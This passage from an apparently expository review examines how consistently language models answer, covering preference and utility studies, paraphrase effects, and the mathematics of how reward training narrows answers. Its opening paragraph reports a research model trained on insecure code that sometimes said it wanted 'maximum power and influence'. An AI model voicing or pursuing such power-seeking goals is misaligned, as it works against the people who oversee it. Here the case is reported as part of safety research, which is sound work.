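The same test gave very different results for models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One of them, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, had an average entropy of 0.89 nats. Asked about unintended goals, it claimed in one reply to want "maximum power and influence" and in another to want to make the world better. This looks more like a hot mess than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the narrow training may have damaged the model in other ways, since its accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 94% to 78%. Several other narrowly trained models became less consistent without losing accuracy on GSM8K. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two of these models, consistency returned to the level of the original model.

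## Questions without a correct answer: preferences and moral choices

A larger model can answer exam questions more consistently because it is more likely to get them right. The choice between receiving a kayak and receiving a horse has no correct answer. If a larger model makes the same choice however the question is worded and the options are ordered, its consistency must have another cause, perhaps a stable preference for one of the two.

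*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on factual questions, such as which of two rivers is longer. The order of mention was the strongest of three surface cues in every model, but the larger models relied more on their own estimates of the quantities. A model that follows such estimates picks the same river in either order, so its consistency reflects the factual information it has learned.

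Choices between outcomes rule out that explanation, but not every explanation based on ability. Almost anyone would rather receive a kayak than have an asteroid hit the Earth, so a small model that chooses inconsistently between them may not have understood the options. A larger model may also be better at recognizing the answer people expect.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of this kind, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive $10" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 chat models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, did the same with the options swapped, and combined the answers into one probability that the model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$.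 A model that always answers "A" therefore gets a probability of 0.5, even though its repeat agreement is perfect.

To test whether a model's choices fit together, they assigned each outcome a utility that varies from one comparison to the next, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

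Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the model should choose the first over the second 76% of the time, the second over the third 76%, and the first over the third 92%. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the means and variances from some pairs and checked how well these estimates predicted the model's majority choice on other pairs.

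Mazeika and colleagues compared models' preferences with their scores on MMLU. Models with higher scores had stronger preferences on average, and their choices fitted a utility function better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Cycles occurred in less than 1% of triples for the largest models, while random choices would produce them in 25%. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

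Stronger preferences can improve all three measures, so these are not three independent findings. In the example above, sampling one choice from each pair would produce a cycle about 10% of the time. Tripling the gaps between the means would reduce this to 0.03% without changing the ranking. The fit would also improve, because the majority choice in a handful of samples is easier to predict when the two options aren't nearly tied. The rarity of cycles still provides some separate information, because a model could choose decisively within every pair and still have cyclic preferences.

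When the free-form test asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. A utility function that predicts choices between A and B well therefore predicts what a model will write much less reliably.

### Newer models and choices with consequences

The good fit holds for more recent models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model on every topic. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model whose name gives its size, averaged 93.6%, close to DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%. So this measure may no longer distinguish small models from large ones, at least on these topics.

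In Mazeika and colleagues' main test, a model's answer had no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer. Cycles again became rarer and preferences stronger with higher capability, measured this time by a composite index of benchmark scores. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite type of question was typically large enough for it to choose the favourite 97% of the time.

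Several of these models also had large position biases, which Wang and colleagues estimated and removed before calculating preference strength. Removing these biases shows more accurately what a model tends to choose, but it leaves out some of the variation a user would see in single answers.

A model can rank items consistently and still give inconsistent dollar amounts for them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. If one item is worth $50 to someone and another is worth $30, a payment of $20 should compensate them for trading the first for the second. A model that answers $35 still ranks the items in the same order, but no single set of values fits all three of its answers. Ford and colleagues conclude that one utility function cannot faithfully summarize such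 judgments.

### When a model can say it has no preference

A forced choice makes a model pick an option even when it has no preference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, with the options presented in both orders, GPT-4o picked whichever was labeled A. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as a strategy the model has learned for expressing indifference. They support this by showing that averaging over both orders makes a model's other choices easier to predict.

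An ordinary position bias would have the same effects, since it decides the answer whenever the model's preference is weaker than the bias. The evidence therefore shows that order effects occur mostly in near-ties, but it doesn't show that the model uses the option letter to express anything.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far above lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in pairs, using one scale with a neutral midpoint for indifference and one without. GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair when it was available. Without it, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study.

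Khan and colleagues argue that such answers are largely a product of the question format. Their result doesn't rule out a weak preference that appears only when the model has to break a tie. GPT-4o may also have learned that equality is the expected answer about human lives, in which case its neutrality on this topic is little evidence of neutrality about kayaks and carbon taxes. But the test does show that a forced choice cannot measure how much a preference matters.

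The way Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates can make a weak preference look extreme. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, using a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Suppose that saving ten times as many people raises utility by only 0.3. A utility gap of 0.3 between two countries then amounts to an exchange rate of ten lives to one. But if both utilities have a variance of 1 and the numbers of lives are equal, the model would choose the favoured country only 58% of the time.

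Format also affected opinions where the available answers stayed the same. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions at temperature zero. They reversed the answer scale or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between human answers from different countries. This is a modest threshold, about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on a four-point scale. Temperature zero may have enlarged the shifts, because a slight change in probability can switch the model's answer when two options are almost equally likely.

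More substantial changes had uneven effects. In one task, models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating clearly shifted the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

### Averages and single answers

Mazeika and colleagues got more reassuring results when they varied wording and format, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, replaced the letters A and B with other labels, and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The fitted utilities correlated strongly between versions. Because these checks mostly covered two fairly capable models, they don't show whether agreement across rewordings rises with model size.

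A high correlation between average utilities still leaves room for many changed choices. If the utilities under two wordings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the two rankings put a randomly chosen pair in opposite orders with probability

$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

The share of pairs whose order reverses is 10% at a correlation of 0.95 and still 4.5% at 0.99. Most reversals occur in pairs with similar utilities, where repeated answers also vary most.

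Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B on five paraphrases in 14 languages, taking one answer per prompt at temperature zero. To discourage refusals, they wrote the start of each answer. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected if the models chose at random.

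Two paraphrases produced the same answer 81% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56. The Qwen3 models had similar chance-corrected agreement on reworded arithmetic, although that comparison involves different models and paraphrases. Jin and colleagues report that the 70B model was more consistent than the 8B model. Two models provide only weak evidence about the effect of size, but the result agrees with the studies of preference strength.

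In a test from October 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues compared averages instead. Their paper, *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, introduced ProtectionBench, a set of 285 questions about a person or animal in little danger and an object about to be damaged. In one, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. The researchers had another model paraphrase the questions and kept the 262 paraphrases that two further models accepted.

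They then took four answers per paraphrase from each of four models. The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Change after paraphrasing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All the intervals include zero. So do the intervals for a second measure, the share of questions on which the person or animal came first at least once. Li and colleagues therefore found no reliable shift, but the interval for Jev, a model that returns only structured decisions, is too wide to rule out a large shift.

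As with prompt templates, the average can stay stable while answers to individual questions change. Asked each original question four times, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose each of the two options at least once on 35% of the questions. For each of these questions, between half and two thirds of the pairs of answers disagree, so two runs of the same prompt disagreed about 18% to 23% of the time overall. If its answers to the paraphrases varied as much, an answer to the original and an answer to its paraphrase must have disagreed at least that often.

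### Strong and weak preferences

ProtectionBench also shows how much consistency depends on the strength of the preference. Li and colleagues added two small sets of ten clearer questions each. One replaced the person or animal with a sturdier object, and the other put the person or animal in real danger. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model never switched between the two choices in four runs, at its lowest reasoning setting:

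| Model | Main questions | Two objects | Real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31 | 100 | 90 |
| dots3-note-prev | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| MiniMax M3 | 25 | 70 | 100 |

Every model was more consistent on the clearer questions. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, switched on more than two thirds of the main questions but never when choosing between two objects. Models that judge other models' replies show a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that position bias was strongest when the two replies were close in quality.

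A model's average choice is a poor guide to the strength of its individual preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of its answers. With random choices at that rate, all four answers would have matched on only 23% of questions. They matched on 92%, so the model had a settled choice on most questions, but that choice differed between scenes. Qwen3.5-27B put the person or animal first in 47% of its answers. All four of its answers matched on 31% of questions, which is much closer to the 13% expected from random choices at its 47% rate.

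More reasoning can turn a weak preference into a strong one. MiniMax M3 stuck to one choice on 84% of the main questions with its adaptive reasoning mode on, up from 25% with it off, mostly because it now chose to deal with the object first. All four human raters had made that choice on every question. The scenes contain physical facts that favour it, which a model can find by reasoning, though Li and colleagues don't treat it as morally correct.

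## Theory: why training for reward concentrates the answers

In the comparisons so far, larger models usually gave more consistent answers and had stronger preferences, but nearly all of those models had also gone through post-training. Size and post-training affect the spread of a model's answers differently. Much of the difference follows from what each kind of training maximizes, and a little algebra shows how.

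### Pretraining reproduces the spread in the text

A base model's loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that texts with a certain beginning continue with answer $i$ in a fraction $q_i$ of cases, and that the model gives this answer a probability of $p_i$. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_i q_i\log p_i = -\sum_i q_i\log q_i + \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

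The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's answers are exactly as varied as the text. If 70% of the texts continue with A and 30% with B, a model that matches this split has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while one that puts 99% on A has 1.39.

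A larger model can match its training text more closely and use more of the context. This concentrates its answers only where the text and context determine the answer. A small model may divide its probability between Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra because it hasn't learned the capital of Australia, while a larger one that has learned it will favour Canberra. But if some writers want a kayak and others want a horse, and the context doesn't indicate which kind of writer this is, a perfect base model of any size would also divide its probability between the two.

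*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same kind of divergence, but with example replies as the target. It should make a model's answers less varied only if the examples are less varied than the answers it already gives. In line with this, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can be more or less varied than their target, depending on the model and the dataset.

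### The best distribution under a reward and a penalty

Training for reward has no such target in the data. A reward $r(y)$ scores each reply $y$, and if the average reward were all that counted, the model could do no better than to give its highest-scoring reply every time. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution $\pi_0$. Training then maximizes

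$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of reply $y$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, takes two steps. Solving the second formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the first formula gives

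$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is the same for every model. The second subtracts a KL divergence, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

For any two replies, $Z$ cancels and leaves a simple rule for their odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

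### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

In RLHF, the scale of the rewards comes from the raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the case of two replies. The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with a probability that depends on the difference in reward:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

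With enough comparisons, the fitted rewards reproduce the raters' split, so the difference in reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training then multiplies the odds between the replies by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. DPO has the same optimum, so the same holds for it.

If 60% of raters prefer $y$, the raters' odds are 1.5. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the model's odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a model that started out evenly divided ends up giving $y$ 98% of the time. From an even start, the share of replies that match the majority's choice, in percent, is:

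| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51 | 60 | 98 |
| 60/40 | 60 | 98 | above 99.99 |
| 80/20 | 80 | 99.9999 | above 99.9999 |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, even when raters are nearly evenly split, the trained model gives the same answer almost every time.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If 40% of them really want a different answer, the model fails to reflect their preference. But if they all want the same answer and often click the wrong button, the minority choices are mistakes, and the model is right to follow the majority. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error.

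### Does the penalty cause the narrowing or prevent it?

Slocum and colleagues attribute lost variety to the KL penalty, while *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof relies on the fact that $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every reply that had any to begin with. But in the table's 80/20 case, the minority reply's probability is one in a million, which is too low for an ordinary test to detect.

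The penalty has two parts. Penalizing KL divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy over replies and, separately, rewarding replies that were likely under the starting model. Both parts have the weight $\beta$. A developer who wants the model to move far from its starting point has to lower $\beta$, which also lowers the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose separate weights, $\alpha$ for entropy and $\beta$ for the pull toward the starting model, which gives

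$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

When $\alpha=1$ and the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, a 60/40 split among raters produces a 60/40 split in the model's answers. In practice, values of $\alpha$ between 1 and the usual setting worked best, because reply quality fell when $\alpha$ was large.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it. This explanation fits better when a developer removes the penalty altogether, since the model's answers would then narrow further. Slocum and colleagues' explanation fits a comparison between the usual penalty and one that gives more weight to entropy.

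### A taste for familiar text

Raters may also prefer a reply partly because it is conventional. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and use the starting model's own probabilities as a measure of how conventional a text is. If $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the bias, the reward is

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

apart from noise. Since $e^{\alpha\log\pi_0(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, the best distribution becomes

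$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When several replies are equally good, as with jokes, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises their starting probabilities to a power above one, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but over whole replies instead of single tokens.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias from 6,874 pairs of replies in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated replies. Both replies in each pair had the same correctness score. On average, raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the reply with the higher probability under the base model, and the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Part of $\alpha$ may reflect good judgment, however, because a clear reply may be both more helpful and more probable than a muddled one that is equally correct.

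It's also unclear how much narrowing these estimates imply. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the power is 6.7, which would shift the probabilities of two equally good answers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.94 and 0.06. But Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from log-likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole reply. If they averaged the log-likelihood over tokens, the effective $\alpha$ for a 100-token reply is 0.0057 and the power is only 1.06. The bias could therefore have a large effect on one-word answers but very little on essays.

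Adding more raters would not remove a bias that they share, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also points out. Zhang and colleagues instead change the request. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same joke each time, but when asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. Some of the variety evidently survived training, even though a user who asks the plain question would not see it.

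### A target with a single peak

Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. The KL divergence in the last formula for $J$ is called "reverse" because the model's own probabilities weight the average. It heavily penalizes a model for giving replies outside the target distribution, but only mildly for omitting some replies within it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that this makes reinforcement learning concentrate on some parts of its target distribution and neglect others.

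GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue instead that answers narrow because the target distribution itself often has only one peak, or mode, even when several replies deserve a high reward. The direction of the KL divergence matters when a model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can match the target exactly, and then both directions give the same result.

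One reason is that the odds grow exponentially with the difference in reward. If two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A reward model rarely gives two replies exactly the same score, so with so small a $\beta$ one reply gets nearly all the probability, even if its lead is small and accidental.

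The weight $\beta$ can also determine which reply wins. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a familiar option had a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one had a reward of 1. The starting model favoured the familiar option by 1.9 in log-odds. The two are equally likely when the gain from the reward cancels this head start:

$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{1.9}\approx0.132$$

Above this value the familiar option leads, and below it the better one does. Counting only these two options, their formula gives:

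| β | P(better option) | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 0.132 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Training for reward therefore doesn't always make a model more consistent. When the reward favours an answer that the model rarely gave before training, moderate training can make its answers more varied, and only stronger training makes them more consistent than they were at the start.

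### Rewards that are only right or wrong

In RLVR, a correct reply typically gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. Two correct replies have the same reward, so the exponential factor is 1 and the odds between them stay at their starting value for any $\beta$.

Suppose a question has two correct answers with starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and six wrong ones with 0.1 each. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the weight of the correct answers by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the wrong answers almost vanish. Repeat agreement rises from 0.16 to 0.63, but the ratio between the correct answers is still three to one. If the question has only one correct answer, as most exam questions do, repeat agreement approaches 1 because the model is nearly always right. The model may still have many ways of working the answer out, and nothing in the formula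 implies that it will favour one of these more than before.

So when a model narrows to one of several correct replies, the cause must be something other than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number. In most of them it was 1, which the starting model already favoured, so a very uneven start could explain those runs. But some settled on 2, which an uneven start can't explain because the optimum never reverses the order of two equally rewarded answers.

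The way training proceeds is one possible cause. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each answer has its own score, the scores determine the probabilities as token scores do, and each update follows the slope of the average reward. An answer's score then changes at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. For two correct answers with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a total probability $w$ of being wrong, the log-odds between them change at the rate

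$$(p_1-p_2)\,w$$

While the model still makes mistakes, training raises the probability of the more common correct answer relative to the rarer one, because the common answer is sampled and rewarded more often. If the two correct answers start at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with a single wrong answer at 0.6, the ratio between the correct answers grows from 3:1 to more than 20:1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01. A KL penalty would bring the ratio back to 3:1, but only if training continued long enough. In a real language model, all answers depend on the same weights, so this calculation shows a possible mechanism but not how strong it is in practice.

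Both proposed remedies for concentration among equally good answers change the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides an outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of being common. GX-Chen and colleagues give each good reply $y$ a bonus of $\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $z$ is the good reply with the highest probability under it. This exactly cancels the starting odds, so all good replies have the same probability in the target distribution. With this change, many runs of the experiment produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

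### Sharpening

A model's answers can also narrow without any outside judgment of their quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use "sharpening" for training that moves a model toward the replies it is already most certain of. In their main case the reward is the starting model's own log-probability, $r(y)=\log\pi_0(y)$, and the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

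This is the typicality formula with $\alpha=1$ and no difference in true quality. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model gives its single most likely reply every time.

Such training adds no information, but it can make a model more accurate if its most probable reply tends to be a good one. Huang and colleagues found some support for this. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions to competition mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled replies often beat greedy decoding.

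Greedy decoding looks for the likeliest token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the likeliest reply. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.6, but in six different wordings with 0.1 each, all beginning with the same word. It answers B with probability 0.4, always in the same words. Greedy decoding starts with the word for A and ends at A, although the likeliest single reply is B. Raising the probabilities of the replies to the tenth power makes B about 175,000 times as likely as A. Sharpening over whole replies can therefore replace a model's usual answer with one that it used to give less often, because B had a fixed phrase and A did not. (Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding does find the likeliest reply once that reply has a probability above one half.)

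Sharpening also requires the model to find its most likely reply. Huang and colleagues show that, for training based on sampling, the number of samples required grows with $1/\pi_0(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is that reply. Short answers are therefore easy to sharpen, but a long proof could require far more samples because the model might almost never write even the most likely version.

### Two wordings that favour different answers

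Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.55 to one wording of a question and 0.45 to another, and otherwise answers B. If each answer has one fixed form, raising the odds of A to the tenth power changes its probability from 0.55 to 0.88 for the first wording and from 0.45 to 0.12 for the second. Agreement between two samples from the same wording then rises from $0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$ to 0.79, while agreement between samples from different wordings falls from $2\times0.55\times0.45=0.495$ to 0.21.

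A reward for A has a very different effect, even if it is small. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A under both wordings and $\beta=0.1$:

| | P(A), first wording | P(A), second wording | Repeat agreement | Agreement between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Odds to the tenth power | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Reward for A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

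Typicality bias and sharpening raise the odds to a power, which multiplies the log-odds and so enlarges any difference between the wordings. A reward that depends only on the meaning of the answer adds the same amount to the log-odds under both wordings, and a large enough addition makes the original difference unimportant. Such a reward can come from a program that checks whether the answer is correct, or from raters who judge the content and ignore how the question was worded.

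If two wordings both give the same answer a probability of 0.55, raising the odds to the tenth power lifts agreement to 0.79, both between repeated runs of one wording and between the two wordings. The average effect therefore depends on how often wordings have the same most likely answer. In Jin and colleagues' trolley problems, two paraphrases did so 81% of the time. If the most likely answer to every wording started at 0.55, average agreement between wordings would rise from 0.50 to 0.68, while agreement between repeated runs would rise to 0.79. Both measures would improve, but the gap between them would grow from almost nothing to 11 points. A tester who relied on repeated runs alone would then overestimate how consistently the model answers across wordings.

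At temperature zero, raising the odds of fixed answers to a power changes nothing, because the most likely answer to each wording stays the same. Any change in agreement across rewordings at temperature zero must therefore come from a reward that favours some answers over others, from the mismatch between replies and answers, or from something the formulas leave out.

### From the best distribution to a trained model

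The formula for $\pi^*$ treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one wording of a question also changes the answers to other wordings. This could make the answers to different wordings more alike if the model learns something about the question's meaning. The formula cannot be used to predict how much more alike they would become.

Training also may not reach the optimum, because developers stop it early and base their updates on a limited number of samples. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that DPO does not guarantee even its basic aim, which is for the model to give the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. How fast token entropy falls during reinforcement learning also has to be measured.

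The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula either. Size can still matter through the starting probabilities, since a larger model that starts at 70/30 will end up more concentrated than a smaller one that starts at 55/45, given the same reward and penalty. It may also affect how closely training approaches the optimum. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know the starting distribution, the reward or $\beta$, so they can't calculate how concentrated the answers should be. They can at best compare a model's answers before and after a stage of training, using both repeated and reworded prompts.

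## Before and after preference tuning

The most direct test of these predictions is to give a model the same prompts before and after preference tuning and compare its answers. Outsiders can usually only compare a base model with the released chat model, which is a rougher test because the two normally differ by supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning. In the first well-known comparison of this kind, the difference was attributed to the wrong stage of training.

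### A favourite random number

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer, even at temperature 1, and often gave a single candidate for the next token a probability above 99%.

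Raising the temperature did not undo this. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense rather than usefully varied. Small changes to the prompt usually left the favourite number the same. An entirely different prompt often produced a different favourite, typically 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* then reported that OpenAI had used a different method on the same feedback data, and text-davinci-002 was later revealed to have been trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. The observations still held, but they were now evidence about the effects of training a model to imitate selected replies.

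*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* repeated the test with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the model did not collapse to 97. On four prompts for random numbers, the base model's token entropy was not consistently higher than that of the two tuned models. The post suggests that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning generally lacks, protects RLHF models from collapse. But two of the four prompts imitated a computer running a random-number program, and in the 2022 post text-davinci-002 had also spread its answers fairly evenly in that format.

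The reply also corrected the 2022 post's comparison between text-davinci-002 and davinci. Commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002. The post had noted that the tuned model's ranking of numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. This would count against simple sharpening, which keeps the base model's ranking, but the observation shows little because davinci was the wrong base model.

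Another commenter objected to measuring the entropy of a single token, because a model's wording can vary throughout its stories even if every story ends with a wedding. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than text-davinci-002's.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided better evidence that post-training makes a model too confident. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. On part of MMLU, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. When a calibrated model answers at temperature 1, its mode share on a question is a fair estimate of the chance that its most common answer is right. After post-training, agreement between GPT-4's answers was a less reliable sign that they were correct.

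### Comparisons with the same starting model

Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, a less ambiguous comparison than one with a base model. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of replies to a single input, which is relevant to how often repeated samples agree. By some measures, it also made replies to different inputs more alike, but this could come from a shared style, which a model can have while still giving varied answers.

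*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B at temperature 1. Each completed the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's completions fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were more scattered. When Mohammadi steered a chat completion away from the model's usual text, the model returned to it.

Mohammadi also had both models continue a sentence about the head of a startup 100 times, and the chat model had lower token entropy. The calculation covers only the five likeliest tokens at each step, so it misses much of the spread when a model is very uncertain. With 100 equally likely tokens, the true entropy is 6.6 bits, but five of them contribute only 0.33 bits. Leaving out the other tokens probably understates the base model's entropy more than the chat model's, so it doesn't explain the difference.

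The chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this design can't separate their effects. Separating them requires intermediate checkpoints, such as those of Olmo 3. The same limit applies to *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), which found that base models did better than their tuned versions at producing random numbers and original writing.

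Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, because they did the preference tuning themselves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, in a fixed data format. They then trained it with DPO to prefer correctly formatted profiles to malformed ones, and sampled 10,000 profiles from each model at temperature 1. They measured variety as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid profiles.

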